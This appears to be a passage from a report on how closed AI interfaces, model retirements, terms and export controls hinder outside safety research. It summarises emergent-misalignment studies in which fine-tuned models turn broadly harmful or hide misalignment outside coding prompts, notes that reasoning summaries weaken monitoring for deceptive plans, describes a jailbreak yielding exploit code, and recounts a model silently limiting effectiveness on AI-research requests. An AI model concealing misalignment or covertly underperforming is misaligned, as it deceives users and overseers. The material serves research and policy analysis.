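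Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disputed that reading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, though neither could tell the two apart. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly changed its default guess. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly. The test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

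In a later test by Chen and colleagues that included composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would produce. The two sides still disagree about how much ability GPT-4 lost, but both accept that its behaviour changed. Changes in behaviour often matter most for safety research. If a model starts refusing a type of request it used to answer, its refusal rate rises even if its capability stays the same.

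Both versions had their own dated names, so a careful user could choose between them. But OpenAI moved the undated name `gpt-4` from the older version to the newer one, so anyone using that name received a different model without editing any code.

### Testing which model is answering

A dated model name helps only if the provider serves that model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. Repeating the prompts matters because models answer with some randomness, so a single reply is not enough to tell.

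The comparison needs a score for how similar two answers are. The gap between the two sources is then

gap = (average similarity of two trusted answers) + (average similarity of two API answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one trusted and one API answer)

If both sources run the same model, the gap is zero apart from chance. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and the API does so 70% of the time, and that identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.82, two API answers with probability 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.66. The gap is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. The tester can check whether chance could explain a gap that large by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and counting how often the gap is at least 0.08.

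The test detected a typical alteration to a model 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. One possible reason is that a host compressed the model to save money. The result does not show that any host meant to deceive customers, or that the differences were large enough to change a study's conclusions.

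The test requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders do not have if the model is closed. They can still save a large set of answers at the start of a project and compare later answers with them. This comparison can show that something has changed since the project began, but not whether the change was in the model or in the provider's filters. It also cannot show whether the provider was serving the stated model at the start.

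Later work has made models easier to identify. Kim describes LLMmap, a method that can recognise the model behind an application after a few exchanges, and a method by Bruckner (2026) that uses only single-token answers to trivial prompts. Bruckner's method found services sold under a company's own brand whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open-weight model.

A provider can make model substitution hard to detect. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text work poorly when a provider makes subtle changes or sends only some requests to a substitute. Token probabilities, if the provider reveals them, give stronger evidence. For most researchers, deliberate substitution is probably a smaller worry than undated model names or a host's undocumented settings. Comparing new answers with a modest set of saved ones can catch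 many of the changes that result from these.

### Snapshots, longer notice and paid capacity

The simplest protection against unannounced changes is to request a model snapshot by its full dated name. Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat 18 studies, and the code for ten of them did not do this. OpenAI promises that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs" of these snapshots, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise.

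Using a dated snapshot does not delay a model's retirement. In Kim's sample, coders agreed on 118 genuine migrations and found six in which a dated model name had caused the failure, because software that requests one exact version stops working when that version is retired. This is a drawback for a commercial product, but in an experiment it is usually preferable to a silent switch because the team learns that the model has changed.

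Longer notice seems to help software projects migrate on time, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Projects migrated late in 89% of the Anthropic cases, where notice was 60 to 114 days, and in 13% of the OpenAI Assistants API cases, where notice was a year. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly 60%.

However, that year-long notice was a single event, and users had to rewrite their code to leave the interface it covered, which may have made them plan ahead. With about six months' notice, 59% of projects moved late from one GPT-4 preview and 97% from another. Across the 13 retirements in the comparison, the link between length of notice and lateness was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

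Unlike a company with a product, a research team needs the model to remain available until others have read its paper and had time to check it. If a team on the ten-month timetable starts work the day before a retirement is announced, six months' notice runs out before the paper appears, while a year's notice leaves about two months after publication. Notice helps most when it comes before the study starts, so published earliest retirement dates are very useful.

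Longer notice would require providers to run old models for longer. Kim leaves out this expense when arguing that longer notice would cost providers little because few customers leave after a retirement. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so each extra month uses chips that the company could use elsewhere. A service reserved for researchers would need less capacity than keeping a model open to everyone, since researchers send far fewer requests than commercial users. Even so, a provider may have to keep a large model loaded on expensive hardware for a handful of users.

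OpenAI says that some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. It publishes no price and refers customers to its sales team. A large institute might find this worthwhile for a long study. The arrangement helps less with replication, because a second team would have to negotiate and pay for its own access or use the first team's, and OpenAI does not promise that either option would be available.

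### Preserved weights and access

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but has set no date.

If Anthropic deleted a model's weights, no later decision, law or payment could bring the model back. As long as it keeps them, it could make the model available again to check a disputed finding, for a court case or for a historical comparison.

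Until it does, the promise does not help an outside team repeat an experiment. The team needs permission to send requests, someone to run the model, and the other parts of the original service, such as the tokenizer, the default settings and any filters. Wolfrath and colleagues similarly say that reproducing a study takes the prompts, settings and output format as well as the weights. A team that has already downloaded an open-weight model does not have to wait for permission.

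Temporary access to a retired model can still be useful, since many replications take only days or weeks. A provider could reopen an old model for a fixed period each year or run approved experiments on researchers' behalf. OpenAI offered a form of temporary access after the Codex protests, but researchers could not plan around it because they did not know who would qualify or when it would end. A published schedule and clear eligibility rules would have made the offer much more useful.

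Before retiring Claude Sonnet 3.6, Anthropic tried out a process for interviewing the model about its deployment. It says it will keep the transcripts of such interviews, along with its own analysis. The transcripts may be useful to later researchers as historical evidence, but they cover only the questions Anthropic asked, so a safety researcher with a new hypothesis needs to question the model itself.

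## What closed interfaces withhold from researchers

Even while a closed model is in service, its API gives outsiders only part of the access that safety research uses. How much this matters depends on the research method.

### Access in published safety research

Bucknall and Trager sort access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having information about it. They separate inspecting from modifying because a provider could allow one without the other. For example, a researcher could switch off part of a model and learn from how its answers change, without seeing the numbers in that part. The information category includes training data, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

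In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers for their review. They started with work published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added papers that cited it. The table counts the papers by how researchers accessed the models they studied. Alignment research here means work on making models behave as users intend, and robustness research means work on making them withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

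| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Open model | Several routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model, and interpretability papers mostly read or changed activations. Which models researchers used also depended on where they worked. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 used only models the firm had built, compared with one of the 18 papers by academics.

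The sample exaggerates the share of internal access because it is drawn from the output of organisations that mostly build their own models. It also leaves out every project that researchers abandoned for lack of access. Bucknall and Trager's interviews with 12 researchers give some idea of those projects. Seven, all based mainly in universities, said access often decided which projects they took on. One of them studied how models respond to fine-tuning and could not do the project without access to fine-tuning, because tuning the largest open models was too expensive and complicated.

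Eight interviewees complained about missing information. In one published case, a writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that the model had never been trained that way. The explanation was wrong, though the observations of the behaviour were still valid.

Seven interviewees also mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One wanted to study how models keep track of words that a user has replaced with x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in studying the ability in them. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2023, and that obstacle has probably gone, but similar ones will arise whenever closed models gain an ability first.

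### Matching methods to access

Behavioural tests need the least access. An ordinary API is enough if the model doesn't change during the test, although one doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that runs large enough for statistical significance were expensive.

A closed model may receive something other than what the researcher typed. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) notes that DALL-E and Gemini added text to users' image requests so that the people shown would be diverse. Anyone measuring bias in those images was therefore measuring the combined effect of the model and the hidden text.

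Studies of calibration need token probabilities. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are right. For a multiple-choice question, the API can return that probability in one request. Without it, the researcher has to ask the question n times and count, and the estimate has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

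where p is the true probability. With p = 0.8 and 100 requests, the standard error is four percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes 1,600 requests per question, or 800,000 for a test of 500 questions.

Rare behaviour is hard to measure by sampling. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If an API returned the probability of each token in any text the researcher supplied, the researcher could multiply them to get the probability of a particular answer without sampling. In August 2023, OpenAI's API listed at most the five most likely tokens at each step, so an unlikely token would usually be missing.

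Interpretability research needs access to a model's activations. In a common method called patching, researchers run a model on two similar prompts and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. For example, the prompts might ask for the capitals of France and Italy. If copying one component's activations from the France run makes the model answer "Paris" to the question about Italy, that component probably carries information about the country. Prompting alone cannot establish this, because many different internal processes could produce the same answers. Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six closed developers in August 2024 and found that outsiders still could not inspect the models' internals this closely.

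### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Researchers need fine-tuning to study how training changes a model's behaviour, and the best-known recent study of this kind depended on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether training a model in one narrow bad habit would change its behaviour elsewhere. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code.

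The fine-tuned model gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code that the data presented as educational did not have this effect either. The insecure code therefore caused the harmful answers only when the model learned to supply it without a legitimate reason.

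*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose on all six benchmarks it used. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods), and 13.4 on the study's own alignment test. Because the replication used its own set of tests, these figures are not directly comparable with the rates Betley and colleagues reported.

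In later experiments, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and found more misalignment than insecure code had caused. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless answers. The models looked safe on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when their instructions mentioned coding. These answers were more frequent when the mixture contained more insecure code. A developer who tested such a model only on the standard questions could wrongly conclude that the harmless examples had removed the misalignment.

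Each of these findings required new training runs. Researchers could not have obtained them from the answers Betley and colleagues had saved, or even from unlimited use of the original fine-tuned model.

### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI opened its self-service fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. It is now closing the service in stages, which OpenAI lists with its model retirements:

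- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could not train another.
- From 6 January 2027, nobody can start a new training run.

This order is particularly bad for replication because teams that had already done this kind of research kept their access longest, while an independent team that had never used the service lost its chance in May.

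OpenAI may have stopped offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o itself even earlier. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, advertised Microsoft's Foundry service as the only place to fine-tune GPT-4o. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that OpenAI offered ordinary fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 models. Microsoft was promoting its own product and the forum user was anonymous, but their accounts agree.

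According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), models that customers have trained on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working when their base models do, on 14 January 2027, only eight days after training ends. The date is uncertain because OpenAI had not listed it as of 3 August, and any later announcement would give less than the six months' notice that OpenAI promises.

Customers cannot download their fine-tuned models, so after GPT-4o's shutdown only the training data, the code and any saved answers will remain. Other researchers will not be able to check whether training GPT-4o on the same data produces similar answers, or whether a new control would remove the effect. Rescoring the saved answers will also be harder if GPT-4o was the judge. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, used it to grade 30 answers to each of Betley and colleagues'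 eight open-ended questions.

Microsoft offers the closest substitute, because its service fine-tunes the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But Microsoft offers the extension only to existing customers and presents it as extra time for them, so it is unlikely to be permanent. Fine-tuning another company's closed model would not replicate the GPT-4o result.

Comparisons between services are also harder to interpret when the services train models differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* trained its GPT models through OpenAI, which adjusted all their weights. It trained Alibaba's Qwen models through another service, Tinker, with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Insecure code reduced alignment in every model, but differences in the size of the reduction could come from the training method as well as the model. Researchers have also reproduced the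 effect on open-weight models, which strengthens the evidence for the general finding but doesn't show what was specific to GPT-4o.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers would like to read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. That works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what led the model to its answer. OpenAI has withheld the raw reasoning of its reasoning models since releasing the first one in 2024, and offers summaries instead.

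One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the hint makes the model switch to C but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. When researchers have only a summary, a missing mention has two possible explanations: either the model left the hint out of its reasoning, or the summary did. A summary could also mention the hint when the original did not. The share of summaries that mention it is therefore

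f × (1 − d) + (1 − f) × a

where f is the share of the original texts that mention the hint, d is the share of those mentions that the summaries drop, and a is the share of the remaining summaries that add one.

Suppose a hint changes 100 of a model's answers, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of them. If the provider's summaries of that reasoning drop a quarter of those mentions and add none, researchers will count 45. They cannot recover the true figure of 60 without knowing how often the summaries drop real mentions and how often they add false ones, and to estimate those rates they need at least a sample of the raw text. If the provider changes how it writes summaries, the model will appear to become more or less faithful even though it hasn't changed.

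In other tests, a researcher edits the model's reasoning, for example by inserting an error halfway through, and lets the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that part of the text. These tests require the raw reasoning and an API that accepts an edited version. Some providers return the reasoning in encrypted form. A model can use it to continue a task, but researchers cannot read it, edit it or move it to another provider.

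A summary that describes a plan to deceive the user is still a good reason to investigate, but one that describes nothing suspicious is only weak reassurance. Raw reasoning at least shows researchers what the model wrote, though the model may also rely on computations it never writes down.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers have serious reasons for withholding access, including the risk of copying. A competitor can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers and gain some of its abilities for the price of the requests. Bucknall and Trager point out that plain text answers are enough for this. Raw reasoning would probably help a competitor more because it contains the steps as well as the result, so a company that has spent heavily on those abilities has an interest in keeping the steps private.

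Detailed access can also reveal the model itself. Researchers have worked out parts of closed models from their token probabilities, and Bucknall and Trager warn that comprehensive access to activations would let someone approximate the weights. Even a model's size may be sensitive, since it gives competitors a target. Training data carries legal risk. Harrington and Vermeulen mention copyright suits against OpenAI, Google and Midjourney and the possibility that a dataset contains illegal material.

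Fine-tuning adds a risk of misuse that is hard to screen for. The emergent misalignment experiments are a reason for caution, because a few thousand coding examples were enough to make a model broadly harmful. A filter for violent or hateful text in a customer's training data would not flag those examples.

Letting customers train its models also costs a provider money, because it has to maintain the training software, check what customers upload and run the resulting models. If training adjusts all the weights, each customer's model is a separate full copy that the provider has to store and load. Fees from a few safety researchers will not cover that expense, and a company may reasonably prefer to spend the computing power on products that many people use.

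### Research APIs

Bucknall and Trager propose that developers build a separate "research API" for outside researchers. It would provide token probabilities, older model versions, families of related models, fine-tuning by a documented method, and more information about each model. The basic proposal does not include access to activations or weights. Researchers would get only the access their project needs, and the most sensitive access would go to those who had earned more trust, perhaps under confidentiality agreements.

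Vetting users and logging their requests would deal fairly well with misuse. A harmful fine-tuned model would stay on the provider's computers, where the provider could monitor its use and delete it.

The same measures would reduce copying but not prevent it. A provider could let a team read a few thousand reasoning texts for a study of faithfulness, and notice if someone tried to collect millions. But even a small leak could help a competitor, since a few thousand good examples can change a model considerably. Contracts and the researchers' reputations would have to deter such leaks. The additional risk seems modest for text answers, which the provider already sells to the public, and larger for raw reasoning.

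Logging helps less for activations, because a provider cannot take back numbers that have already leaked. A better arrangement is for the provider to run the researcher's code. The non-profit OpenMined has proposed a scheme in which researchers write their analysis using mock data and a mock model, then apply it remotely to the real system. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much information this could protect. One thought that researchers could map which parts of a model affect an answer without seeing the underlying numbers. Another thought that even such a map would reveal a lot about the design, including the number and size of the model's components.

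Vetting and logging both add to the cost. If researchers learn how a developer trained a model but confidentiality terms prevent them from publishing it, their readers cannot fully judge the conclusions.

Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers ran almost all the existing programmes for giving researchers access and could favour research that suited their own priorities. Anthropic, for example, gave API credits to the National AI Research Resource pilot, an American public programme, but not for research on model safety. Even the UK government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had trouble getting the access to unreleased models that companies had promised.

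Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an independently run programme, somewhat like the European Union's for social-media data. An independent body could stop a company from rejecting a study merely because the results might embarrass it, though the company would still have to build the interface.

Developers have built parts of such a system. For a public testing event at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere supplied models through special APIs that allowed many requests and did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. Participants used secure laptops and had a process for reporting the flaws they found. The event showed that companies can relax their usual rules under supervision, at least for text answers over a few days.

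Most of the other programmes that Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed made the ordinary API cheaper. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection all accepted applications for subsidised access, and OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits to the American pilot for work on safety, evaluations and social effects. Credits help pay for the 800,000 requests of a calibration study, but they do not give researchers access to activations.

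Of the features Bucknall and Trager asked for, OpenAI's customers could most easily use fine-tuning, which OpenAI is now ending. The National Deep Inference Fabric already provides much of what a research API would need for work on activations, but only for open-weight models, so researchers cannot use it to study GPT-4o or Claude.

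## Contracts, approvals and exclusions

Researchers can also lose the use of a model whose API still works. The provider's terms may forbid the experiment, the provider may close the researcher's account, or a government may bar the provider from serving certain people. Better software and common request formats do not solve these problems, because the researcher lacks permission.

### Terms of service

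Safety testers often try to make a model do what its owner prohibits. To learn whether a model will help someone write a computer virus, a tester has to ask it for one. Harrington and Vermeulen compared the rules of six closed developers in 2024 and found that all six banned illegal uses, harm to others and harmful content. All but Cohere said they monitored users to enforce these rules. Developers have trouble telling testers from criminals through monitoring, since both send the same requests.

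Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts, without a refund, belonging to researchers who were checking whether its image generator copied protected works. Harrington and Vermeulen write that enforcement seemed rare overall, but a count of suspensions misses anyone who avoided a risky test because they needed the account for other work.

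OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also prohibit using their models to develop competing ones in their terms. It isn't always clear how this applies to safety research. For example, if a team trains a small model on a closed model's answers to study how unwanted behavior passes from one to the other, the small model might count as a competitor.

Restrictions on publishing mainly affect people whom a developer invites to test a model before release. These testers see the model earlier than anyone else outside the company, but they may not be free to say what they found, because developers worry about leaks of what the model can do and expect testers to keep quiet. Anthropic and Inflection chose experts in fields that matched their own priorities, particularly biosecurity, while OpenAI recruited publicly for a standing network of testers.

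### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour). To distinguish these researchers from criminals, a developer could let an independent body such as a university vouch for them in advance, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

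The legal risk to testers is real but probably small. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over it. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that someone with legitimate access to a database does not break this law by using it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen read the case to mean that a tester who sends prompts through an ordinary account has arguably only broken a contract. The Justice Department has said that it will not prosecute security researchers who act solely in good faith.

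Neither of these removes all the legal uncertainty. The department's policy does not stop a company from suing, and a test for bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research. A separate copyright law allows suits against people who get around technical protections. The European Union has only encouraged its member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers. A university with its own lawyers can manage this uncertainty more easily than an independent researcher can. Most testers, though, are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued, so the technical safe harbour would probably help them more.

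Developers had adopted only part of the proposal by August 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere paid outsiders for reports of security flaws, such as a way to steal another customer's data. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised legal protection for good-faith security research. Harrington and Vermeulen could not establish whether any developer extended this protection to safety research, such as testing whether a model can be made to give dangerous advice.

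Anthropic has since announced a programme through which security researchers can submit "jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards, if they concern hacking (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It promised to review the submissions but did not mention protecting the accounts of people who send them.

It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. A shared scale would help researchers show that a flaw is serious, or that a government is overreacting to a minor one. But the companies writing it also sell the models that researchers will test.

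### Fable 5 and research on AI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted partners. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes an unusual restriction in the documentation, under which the model would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic said it was worried about AI development speeding up, while critics suspected that it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

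Hiding the restriction damaged research more than an open refusal would have. Safety researchers want to know how well models can do AI research, because a model that does it well could speed up the development of its successors. Anyone who measured this ability in Fable 5 might have recorded a weak result without knowing that Anthropic had caused it. Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the secrecy reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have.

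Anthropic apologised within two days and said it would make the safeguards visible, but it kept the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse policy. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but that doesn't follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one.

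Lambert suggested that Anthropic check who its users are and give academics and non-profit researchers access without these safeguards. This would be more targeted, but Anthropic would decide who qualifies.

Some teams could not accept Fable 5's terms. Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if it flags a violation, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model for this reason. A research team that has promised its interviewees confidentiality may have to do the same.

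### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

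The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, this jailbreak gave attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so the government had reason to care whether they worked.

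By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to the Commerce Secretary that questioned this new use of export controls. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. S&P Global (2026) reported that, later in July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

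OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, came under similar limits without a public order. According to an AFP story in Dawn, OpenAI agreed shortly after Anthropic's withdrawal to let the government approve every customer for the model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a request to limit it to vetted partners. Under either arrangement, an outside researcher could not get access just by opening an account and paying.

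#### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and confidentially. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. One rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals of all countries.

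A harder legal question is whether using a model through an API counts as receiving an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends prompts to Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights or code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

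The government's best argument is probably that a foreign company could use the answers to copy some of the model's abilities. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can sometimes work out the source code of ordinary software from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export. But Lawfare, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the question unanswered.

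Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such controls can cover people who use a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools. A university group with foreign students might therefore have to check the nationality of everyone who can run its testing software, or apply for a licence.

#### Effects on research

Most of the evidence about harm to research concerns what people feared would happen. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the organiser of the open letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Nobody seems to have counted the interrupted projects, as was done for Twitter. The number may be small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The same order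 against a model that researchers had used for a year would have stopped far more work.

Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes. The order's terms also seem to cover the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A close relationship with a developer therefore does not protect a research team from a government order. The settlement applied only to these two models, so the government could act the same way against another model.

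The service that returned in July also differed from the one that Anthropic had suspended. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless programming requests. When the filter blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A test that ignores these notices measures a mixture of two models:

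score = (1 − b) × F + b × O

where b is the share of requests blocked, and F and O are the success rates of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of a set of programming tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 60%, and that the blocked tasks are no harder than the rest. If the filter blocks 5% of the tasks, the score is 79%. If a stricter filter blocks 20%, the score falls to 76%, although neither model has changed. Researchers can avoid this error by recording the notices and scoring the blocked tasks separately. They could not have done so with the hidden restriction on AI research.

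### Cursor and commercial withdrawal

A provider can also withdraw permission because a customer has changed owners. Cursor is a programming tool that gives users access to models from several companies. The Center for AI Safety reported that on 16 June 2026 SpaceX exercised an option to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. SpaceX is the parent of xAI, which competes with OpenAI. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date.

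That gives Cursor's users 76 days to prepare, and those who only need an OpenAI model can get one elsewhere. Researchers who study how programmers work with OpenAI's models inside Cursor will have to finish within that time. The case also shows that an intermediary gives limited protection against lock-in. Cursor made it easy to switch between models, but it could offer only those whose owners were willing to supply them.

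### Trusted evaluators or wider access

Developers could respond to these problems by giving a few trusted outsiders much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In early October these pledges were less than a month old, and it was too early to tell how much the evaluators would see or be free to publish.

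The case for this approach is much the same as for a research API. A developer can show a few vetted people evidence that it would not give to thousands of customers. These evaluators could find problems that ordinary users would miss and warn the developer before the model's public release.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects that a handful of companies decide who may work with the best models and which questions those people may study. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But he compares AI safety to medicine and aviation, which improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

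The aviation comparison only partly supports him. Official accident investigators have access to wreckage and flight recorders that other engineers lack. Other engineers can learn from their work because the investigators publish detailed reports and the airline involved does not choose who investigates. A few evaluators with deep access could serve AI safety in much the same way if they were similarly independent.

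The Fable 5 episode offers some evidence for each side. American agencies, the UK institute and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's statement in Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. They found no universal jailbreak, one that defeats all the safeguards, but the Amazon researchers found a narrow one within days of the release. This suggests that extra testers help, but Amazon is a close partner of Anthropic, so its finding is weak evidence of what independent academics would have found.

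Better evidence would come from letting embedded evaluators and outside researchers test the same model without seeing each other's results. If the evaluators find a serious flaws, the outsiders find b, and c flaws appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

total = a × b / c

Ecologists use this formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the evaluators find 20 flaws and the outsiders find 15. If 12 flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 25, and the two groups have found 23 of them, only three of which the outsiders added. If only three flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100 and the groups have found 32. Most of the flaws are then still unknown, and restricting who may look for them would be a serious mistake.

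The formula assumes that both groups had a fair chance of finding every flaw. Evaluators with access to raw reasoning may find flaws that outsiders could not see, which would reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate. A fair comparison would therefore apply the formula only to flaws discoverable through the API. A separate count of the flaws that required deeper access would show how much that access is worth.

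Konwinski's concern also depends on what evaluators may publish. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new models, but officials reportedly told it in June to stop making its evaluations public, according to the Center for AI Safety. Its evaluations can still help a developer fix a flaw, but other researchers cannot check them. Regularly publishing findings that Anthropic or OpenAI disputes would be good evidence that embedded evaluators are independent. But if their contracts let the companies delay or edit those findings, the public will still have to rely largely on the developers' own accounts.

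## Reasoning state, test harnesses and common interfaces

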